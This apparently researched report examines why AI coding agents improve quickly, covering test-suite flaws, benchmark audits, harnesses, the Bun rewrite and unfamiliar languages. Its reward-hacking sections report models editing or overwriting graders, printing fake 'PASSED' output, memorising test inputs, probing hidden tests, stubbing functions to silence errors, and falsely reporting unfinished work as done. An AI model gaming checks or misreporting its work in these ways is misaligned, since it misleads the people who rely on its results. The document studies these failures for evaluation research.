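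The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new problems scored with the larger kind of test suite. Zhang then examined all 2,821 wrong answers that the original tests had rewarded and found real bugs in about 48%. The untrained model already produced the same wrong programs, and their share of the rewarded answers did not grow over 400 training steps. The training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model already made without teaching it to look for gaps in the tests. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Larger models, longer training or harder tasks could produce different results, but the experiment shows that tests can be useful for training even when they give a misleading score.

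Training can fail badly when a model can trigger the checker's errors at will. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment on arithmetic in which the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another experiment, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that graded it. It ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, which explains why some studies find noisy rewards harmless and others find them disastrous.

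### Right code that fails

OpenAI's audits are the best evidence that tests reject correct work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not request, and 5.1% had other faults. These add up to the 59.4% mentioned earlier.

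One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type annotations when it draws diagrams of a program. The project's own fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before the tests run. In a sympy task, the original patch fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the model receives the report for only one.

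A model can also pass these tests from memory. To pass one Django case, a patch must add a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including this one. A stronger programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have scored lower.

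The problems that OpenAI found to be flawed already make up about one in six of SWE-bench Verified, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the fact that maintainers had accepted every original fix, which shows that those fixes were good but not that other good fixes would pass the tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. A filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Coding agents supervised by a researcher examined these and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Engineers, working five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Most faults were of four kinds: tests that were too strict, requests that omitted requirements the tests enforce, misleading requests, and tests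 that checked too little.

Scores on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models failed every broken task, no model could score much above 70%, so the best result must include passes on at least 56 broken tasks, even by the lower count. Weak tests explain some of these passes, but the agents classified only about 30 tasks (4.1% of the total) as having weak tests. On the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. The top score therefore reflects both passes that were too easy and failures that were unfair, so it is hard to say whether it is too high or too low.

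Rejecting correct code also affects what a model learns. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on solutions that had passed tests written by another model. Requiring two tests per problem instead of one raised the model's average score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it. The extra tests mostly removed hard problems from the training set. This mattered because, in a separate comparison, a model trained mostly on hard problems scored 6 points higher than one trained mostly on easy problems, even though the researchers had relaxed the tests to fill both sets.

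### Patches that pass and that maintainers would refuse

A project's maintainers judge a patch by more than its tests. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of SWE-bench's twelve projects, to review 296 AI-written patches as they would ordinary contributions. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the SWE-bench tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

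The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68%. METR treated that rate as the highest a model could be expected to reach, so a 34% acceptance rate became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores averaged 24.2 points below their SWE-bench scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches that pass the tests.

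Some patches that passed the tests did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests do not measure. Claude Opus 4 got noticeably more patches past the tests than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but hardly more past the maintainers, who rejected many of the additional ones for poor code quality alone.

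The maintainers in METR's study overlooked missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply, and this favoured the models. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after criticism, so a refused patch might have been accepted after one round of comments. METR does not claim that the models cannot meet the maintainers' standards. The study also found the gap widening by 9.6 points a year, but this trend weakens when the comparison includes only the leading model of each period, and none of the models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

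The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found valid ones for only one of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which took problems that a strong model kept failing and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether the failed patches were correct. A test that could reject a correct solution doesn't change the result for a patch that is wrong anyway.

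### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. An agent might write the expected answers into its program, edit the grader, or fit its code to the visible tests and ignore the rest of the request. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvilGenie* (2025) found some hacking by all three commercial coding agents it tested, and much more on ambiguous problems, although only nine of its 154 problems were ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as the models improved, but the paper notes that hacking may have moved to harder tasks.

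*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent builds a system such as a database from a written specification and a set of visible tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification requires. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores widened as programs got longer. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in lines of code. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a working compiler.

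Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent that tries and fails to make its features work together produces the same gap as one that memorises the tests. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect under either explanation. Someone who sees only the passing tests faces the same risk in both cases.

METR (2026) had to decide how to count such behaviour when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had tested with the same harness.

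| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. That difference equals almost two years of progress at one doubling every five months, the pace of METR's series from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. The lowest value may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Ignoring the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three values robust, and it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

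Overfitting to visible examples is less blatant than cheating but may be more common. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) tested coding agents on building other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In the tasks that started from nothing, the builder received written requirements and two example cases, and the finished agent was then tested on six hidden cases. Eleven of the 50 builds scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples by the end of development, but these eleven averaged only 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. The best of the five models averaged 19.1 on the hidden cases.

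Much of this failure has causes other than hacking. The hidden cases deliberately test requirements that the examples leave out. Of the runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% failed basic checks, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time. The study also did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. But builders sometimes hid their failures from the customer. In 6 of 42 final reports on these builds, the builder claimed to have finished work that its own records showed was unfinished.

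### Better tests, hidden tests and reviewers

One remedy is to write better tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. Gureja and colleagues used a similar method to select training examples. Tests aimed at edge cases raised the trained model's score by 3 points over simple tests, and tests designed to separate competing solutions added another point. Accepting solutions that failed some of the tests also helped when the tests were these stronger ones, but did harm when they were simple.

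Models can write tests easily, but often write them badly. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 61.9% of model-written tests for repair tasks were defective and rejected the correct patch. Stronger tests also don't guarantee a stronger model. In Zhang's experiment, stronger tests removed the inflated reward but barely improved the model's ability.

Hiding tests makes a score more informative, because an agent cannot fit its code to cases it never sees. But the gaps in *SpecBench* and *AgentSWE* show that it doesn't make the code better, and GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to extract information about hidden tests. In training, the reward still depends on the hidden tests, so a model can learn to exploit what they fail to check without reading them. Showing the agent more examples did not raise scores when Wang and colleagues tried it. When they went from two example cases to four, average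 scores on hidden cases stayed about the same for one task (34.3 and 33.2) and fell for another (from 33.5 to 15.2), though with only three builds per condition, the drop may be chance. When they asked the agent to write its own test cases, one task's average rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is also within the normal variation between builds.

Human reviewers notice problems that no test covers, but they are slow and inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. OpenAI needed five engineers to review each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro, and that much review would be far too expensive for the hundreds of thousands of attempts in a training run.

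Models are cheaper reviewers, but they make more errors than a simple check where one is available. On a set of mathematics problems covered by Gupta and Joshi, a model used as a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a program that compared answers by rule accepted none. Some judges are also easy to fool. In one training run, 94% of the outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:" because the judge accepted it. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, since nine leading models made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. A model that reads the code can also miss failures. When a model reviewed the source code of the *AgentSWE* builds, it rated those that scored zero on the hidden cases nearly as high as the rest (44.2 against 45.8, excluding the weakest builder).

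Models may be more useful for checking tests than for replacing them. OpenAI's agents and engineers agreed on the type of fault in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. The agents were least reliable at identifying tests that check too little and so let wrong code pass. They flagged this fault in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, while the engineers flagged it in 9.4%.

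## Compilers, terminals and version control as an interface for models

Programmers' tools can help a model while it works as well as during training. Unlike a reward, their feedback arrives during an attempt and doesn't change the model's weights. A failed attempt that receives only a reward of zero in training may have produced dozens of error messages, each of which the model could respond to as it worked.

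### What each tool gives an agent

In a terminal, commands and their output are both text. One command can search a whole project, and when no command does the job, the agent can write a script. *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel, 2026) measures how much this helps on 6,840 generated editing tasks of increasing size, such as passing a new parameter through a chain of functions. Models that had to rewrite the code in one reply, without tools, got worse as the tasks grew. Agents with a terminal searched with `grep` or wrote scripts to make the edits, which kept them almost perfect except when the number of instructions grew. On the largest of the other tasks, GPT-5.4 Mini with tools beat the stronger GPT-5.5 without them. But when agents had to merge two classes while preserving every difference between them, their accuracy fell as the code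 got longer. Such a merge is hard to script because the agent has to understand what each line does.

Some terminal commands give poor feedback. If an agent uses `sed` to replace text that isn't in the file, the command changes nothing and still reports success. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) encouraged agents to write their own tools during a task, including an editor that prints a warning when it can't find the text to replace. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, and three other models gained 3.2 to 3.4 points.

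A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, usually giving the file, the line and a reason. A type checker finds mismatched values without running the program. The reason for an error may be more useful to a model than its location. In *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote formal descriptions of optimisation problems. Adding the line number to a bare "Syntax error" made almost no difference, but explaining the fault and how to fix it helped markedly. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) reports that compiler errors raised the scores of most of the small models it tested by three to four points. Programming tools also work out where each name is defined and used, but they usually present this through editors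 designed for people, as Zhang (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*.

During a session, tests give an agent more information than the pass or fail recorded in a reward. The output usually names the failing test, compares the expected value with the actual one and lists the function calls that led to the failure. An agent can also write its own test. In the SWE-agent experiments by Yang and colleagues, the agent usually started by writing a script to reproduce the bug or by searching for its cause. From the fifth turn on, its two most common actions were editing a file and running Python.

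Version control software, usually Git, keeps earlier versions of a project. An agent can use it to list exactly which lines it has changed and to undo them if an idea fails, so it can try riskier changes. When an agent is tested on a bug that has already been fixed, the project's history can also contain the fix. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) first ran agents on SWE-bench Verified with web access, and 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's own fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network.

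Giving each agent its own container lets many agents work at once without one agent's mistakes damaging the others' copies. Containers also make grading more trustworthy, because the tests can run separately from the agent. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that when the grader ran in the agent's own container, the agent could replace the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. They now apply the agent's patch to a fresh container and run the tests there.

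### From error message to fix

Suppose an agent has to report the average price in a data file, and its program contains `sum(row["price"] for row in rows) / len(rows)`. Python stops at that line with `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'str'`, because the program tried to add text to a number. The agent prints a row, sees the price stored as the text `'4.00'`, and converts each price with `float()`. The second run stops with `ValueError: could not convert string to float: ''`, so at least one price is blank. The agent adds `if row["price"]` to skip the blanks, and the third run prints an average.

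The agent could use each error message to find the next thing to fix, but the program's answer is still wrong. The sum now skips the blank rows, but `len(rows)` still counts them. For prices of 4, 6 and a blank, the program prints 3.33 instead of 5. No error message appears because the program is valid. To find this mistake, the agent needs a test case whose answer it already knows.

### The SWE-agent experiments

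Part of SWE-agent's advantage came from the design of its commands. On 300 SWE-bench cases, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% with an ordinary shell and 18.0% with those commands. Yang and colleagues then changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Interface | Cases solved |
| --- | --- |
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
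| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Window of 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% |

Showing search results one at a time, as many editors for people do, was worse than having no search command. The agent tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context space. The syntax check helped because failed edits tended to lead to more failures. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. A three-point difference in the table is only nine cases, so the smaller differences could be chance. Removing the edit command made a difference of 23 cases, which is harder to attribute to chance.

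### How much the harness still matters

Some recent comparisons suggest that the choice of harness still makes a big difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same model scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens. A forum post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, argued that much of the recent improvement in real-world ability came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR missed this by testing models in its own harness.

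METR (2026) had already compared the harnesses in a February note. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result. It did the same for GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, METR's own harness, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them. When METR recalculated the horizons on random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed the result.

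The transcripts suggest that Claude Code and Codex brought no major improvement in METR's tests partly because they are mostly meant for working with a person, and the tests had no user. GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering to do more, though nobody was there to reply. The note covers only two models, but METR's earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex with other models had not shown major improvements either. METR thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version specialised for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubts that it would more than double the time horizon.

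Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs of the same combinations to see how much scores change by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness altered about as many. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a bash shell, and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

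Some combinations of model and harness can still do badly. OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently in part because it did not continue replies that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. The choice of harness also changed cost, by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another. Dan and colleagues likewise found that, for open models, changing the harness affected cost more than accuracy.

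A terminal and a loop therefore seem to matter much more than what developers add to them, at least for strong models. GPT-4 Turbo needed an editor built for it, but current models do about as well with the shell programmers already used. This supports the claim that programming tools happened to suit language models.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so the source is a company's account of its own product.

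Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and many of its bugs came from freeing memory too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate it to Rust by hand. He did it in 11 days as the only engineer, supervising about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that assign tasks to many agents.

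Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote a guide from the conversation. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he started translating all 1,448. Within minutes, agents sharing one copy of the project used Git commands that set aside or erased each other's work. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so he put 64 agents in four copies and banned those commands. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections. At the peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

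The compiler then produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which a script divided among the agents. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders, so Sumner changed the instructions to stop this. The agents next fixed crashes in Bun's basic commands and then failing tests. Two days after the first full test run on the project's servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. When Sumner merged the new version, all tests passed on six platforms, and he reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any. On one Linux system, the suite ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million checks. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

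Few jobs of this size are so easy to check. The old program specified what the new one should do, so the agents had few design decisions to make. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, not in the language of either version, and could run unchanged on both. The work also split into thousands of files and errors that agents could handle separately. Anthropic (2026) calls the tests a built-in referee and advises teams to check the tests themselves by running them on deliberately broken code. Sumner's colleague Mike Krieger had no such suite when he moved a Python tool to TypeScript, so he ran seven realistic scenarios through both versions and treated any difference as a bug.

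In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, argues that passing the tests is weak evidence that a million lines of new code are sound, because the same tests had missed many bugs in the old version. He also calls the code unreviewed. Sumner says that he read much of it and that agents reviewed every line, but no person seems to have read it all. The tests were good evidence that the new version behaved like the old one in the cases they covered, and Rust's compiler catches some of what they miss. Even so, Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a check that a condition holds. Release builds leave out the Rust equivalent, so they skipped that work, while debug builds behaved correctly.

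There is some outside evidence that the result works. In July, the programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun. He also noted that the Rust version had not yet appeared in an ordinary numbered release of Bun.

### Work without these tools

Most other office software is harder for an agent to use. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that software is designed mainly for people and that developers should redesign it so machines can call it directly. An agent that works through windows and buttons has to interpret a picture of the screen, and a click in the wrong place may produce no message. *CUA-SWE* (2026) combines coding with the use of graphical programs, but its tasks still end in software that tests can check. In a meeting, an agent could not go back and try a different opening, and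 people's reactions may be polite, vague or days late. Laboratory work uses up materials, and a laboratory cannot be quickly copied to run many attempts in parallel.

Some programming work has a similar problem, because slow programs reduce how often an agent can correct itself. An agent can run a ten-second check 360 times in an hour, but a half-hour job only twice. Krieger ran the type checker inside every loop because it took seconds, while Sumner kept the Rust compiler out of the translation stage because it took minutes. Several of Bun's tests took more than a minute and timed out in debug builds.

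An agent also can't test code against a service it can't reach. Liu and Han left out eight SWE-bench Verified tasks because checking them required a public web service. In a company, the obstacle is more likely to be a missing password or a production database that is too risky to open to an experimental agent. The agent can write a stand-in for the service, but the stand-in will reproduce any mistakes in the agent's understanding of the real one.

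Undocumented company systems cause a different problem, because the tools work but nobody has written down what the results should be. An agent can read the code of an old billing system and find that it treats one customer differently. If the reason is an agreement that only the sales manager remembers, the agent has to ask the sales manager.

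## Which cause matters most: languages and fields where one is missing

In ordinary Python work, coding agents have plentiful examples, regular syntax, automatic checks and text-based tools, so their success there can't show which of the four matters most. Work that lacks one of them is more informative. Some programming languages have almost no public code, mathematics has less training text than programming, law and literature have no automatic check, and desktop software is awkward for a model to operate.

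### Languages with almost no public code

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on four esoteric languages, which hardly anyone uses for real work. Public code contains roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files. Befunge-98 and Whitespace files are about ten times rarer than Brainfuck files, and Shakespeare files are about a hundred times rarer.

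Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that move along a row of cells, change the current cell by one, read or print a character, and loop. To move a number into the next cell, a programmer writes `[->+<]`, which subtracts one, steps right, adds one and steps back, repeating until the original cell is zero. A cell holds only values from 0 to 255, so a program has to handle larger numbers digit by digit. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can cross in four directions. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

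Every language had the same 80 introductory problems, such as sorting a list or finding a greatest common divisor, and models solve nearly all of them in Python. The agents received a short reference card for the language and worked through the problems in order, keeping their files from one to the next. They could run programs on their own inputs without limit but submit only three times per problem. To solve a problem, a submission had to pass all six hidden tests, and the agent learned only how many it had passed. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. "Xhigh" is a setting that lets the model reason for longer.

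| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

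These differences are stable, since two further sessions per agent never changed a count by more than two problems. They are also far larger than on SWE-bench Verified, where the same six models score within 6.6 points of one another. The scores don't rise with the amount of public code. Sonnet 4.6 solved 15% of the problems in Brainfuck, the most common of the four languages, and 70% of those in Shakespeare, the rarest.

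The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck themselves. On the fourth problem, adding two integers, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and use a function to calculate the number of steps between cells. It extended this generator for later problems.

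Sharma and colleagues then barred the two best agents from using another language to generate code. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The choice of familiar language mattered much less. Opus solved 64 problems with a generator in Python, 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust, while GPT-5.4 solved between 77 and 79 in all three. To enforce the ban, the researchers took away the agents' shell, so part of the drop may come from losing other scripts, such as those for testing.

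The study supports feedback as a cause, because the best agents wrote working programs in languages they had hardly seen, and Opus solved more problems when it was allowed to run its code more often on each one. But the study supports prior knowledge at least as strongly. The agents succeeded at Brainfuck by turning it into a Python problem, and they had learned Python from an enormous amount of public code. Haiku 4.5 had the same feedback but solved only about four of 80 problems, however often it was allowed to run its code.

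Another experiment shows what the weaker agents lacked. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both on its own and with written advice based on Opus's work, which included using a generator. With a small library of helper code for building generators, and no solved problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library, while Haiku went from 4 to 3 and then 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the strategy once someone had built the hard part, but Haiku still could not.

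The companies don't publish their training data, so some of these models may have trained on more Brainfuck than the public record suggests. But extra training data would not easily explain why the models did so much worse when they had to write Brainfuck directly.

### Common and less common languages

Without feedback, models do much worse in unfamiliar languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on writing programs in a single attempt. In Gleam and MoonBit, two languages with next to no training data, success rates ranged from 0 to 20% and averaged 9%. On a harder set of problems, the best result was 1%. In languages that are merely uncommon, such as Lua and Haskell, the models often did about as well as in Python or Java. This suggests that a model needs either a certain amount of code in a language or a way to test its attempts, and that code beyond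 that amount adds little. These results are only loosely comparable with those for the esoteric languages, where the models and problems were different and the agents had a reference card.

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages, with all the tests visible. With duplicates removed, The Stack v2 has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. The table compares Python with OCaml. A problem counts as solved if any version the agent wrote passed every test, and the last column compares how many tokens the model wrote on the same problems.

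| Model | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml | Tokens in OCaml, relative to Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 97% | 1.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 99% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 95% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.6 | 84% | 77% | 1.69 |
| Gemma 4 | 84% | 62% | 1.44 |

With tests to run, the three strongest models solved almost as many problems in OCaml, the rare language, but needed more work to do so. Scarce data can't explain all of that extra work, because GPT-5.5 also needed 30% more tokens in Java, which is as common as Python in The Stack v2. Scarcity seems to have hurt Gemma 4, the weakest model in OCaml. Of its failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile, and it often kept the same algorithm while trying to get the syntax right.

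The stronger models also used Python as an intermediate step on the OCaml problems. GPT-5.5 ran some Python on 27% of them. On one problem, Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns working out the method in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests the first time.

Contest problems are short, and the choice of language may matter more for larger programs. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex built 34 chess engines in 17 languages. They produced at least one working engine in every language, but strong ones only in mainstream compiled languages. Compiled engines run faster and can examine more moves, so the difference may have little to do with training data.

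*LoLBench* (2026) consists of long development tasks in large software systems. The median of 28 agents completed no tasks in six of the seven language groups. Agents did better in Python, C and C++, and Rust than in the other languages, although Rust has far less public code than Python. The tasks differ between languages, so some groups may be harder. The harness, the software around the model, also made a large difference, unlike in the SWE-bench Verified runs by Liu and Han. Claude Opus 5 completed 32.0% of the Python tasks in Claude Code and 8.0% in OpenCode. On work this long, the harness may matter a great deal even when the language is familiar.

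### Mathematics

Models have probably come closer to expert level in mathematics than in programming, although they train on less mathematics than code and mathematicians rarely publish their failed attempts or their referees' objections. A likely reason is that mathematical work can be checked more reliably.

A faulty argument can still arrive at the right number, so comparing a numerical answer with the known one doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. A formal proof in Lean does, because Lean checks every step. A test suite for a sorting function might try 50 lists, whereas a proof that the function works covers every possible list. If someone has written the theorem down wrongly, the model can still prove something other than what the mathematician meant. But a mathematical statement normally contains the whole requirement, while a request for a software change leaves much of it out.

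Mathematics therefore suggests that a good check can make up for having fewer examples. Training on code may still have helped, because Lean is a programming language and a model that writes formal proofs in it is programming. Mathematics is also regular and works through text, as programming does, so this case can't separate the effect of the check from the effects of regularity and text.

### Law and literary prose

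Law and literature have the opposite combination: a great deal of public text but no general way to check the work. A program can confirm that a judgment cited in a legal brief exists and contains the quoted words. But it may take a dispute years later to show whether a contract clause protects the client, and two good lawyers may disagree about it beforehand. Readers also disagree about how good a novel is, and no program can settle the disagreement.

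Developers can still reward answers that people prefer or that another model rates highly, but such rewards are slower or easier to exploit than tests. We might therefore expect models to be weaker in these fields than the amount of text suggests. Results from METR's newest tasks also suggest this, because models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

OpenAI's figures for its own staff are evidence for the opposite, since agents there did better at communication than at building research infrastructure. But a slightly clumsy message is still useful, while a slightly wrong program may be useless.

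Fields without an automatic check are also hard to compare with coding, because researchers measure progress most closely where a computer can grade the answers. A model could get much better at writing novels without the improvement appearing on any chart. Some of the apparent lead in coding may come from this difference in measurement, but not all of it, since programmers also pay for the tools.

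### Office work with a grader

For many desktop tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether a spreadsheet's totals are right or a meeting is in the calendar at the agreed time, even though the software is awkward for a model to use. Office work also usually lacks public examples. According to *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main obstacle to training a model for office work is that companies keep real examples private, while existing training data for agents concentrate on web navigation, search and software engineering. The developers of Solar Open 2 therefore had to generate office tasks artificially.

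*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that supplied tools, checks and tasks together. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits if customers believe that office tasks also improve coding. The 363 training tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no software engineering. The model used the office services through text commands instead of windows and buttons, and a program graded the final state of the files and services.

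The team started from Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba. The model rarely got far enough on its own to pass, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Then they used reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per task and a reward equal to the share of the grader's criteria that an attempt met.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
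| Office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The trained model solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro than the original did. It solved 77 that the original had failed, so it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved. Its working habits changed more than its score. It ran the project's tests in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%, and its patches added 112 lines on average instead of 416. In one task, both versions replaced a component in a web application. The original checked that the new functions existed and stopped, though other files still called the old ones. The trained version searched for those calls and updated them.

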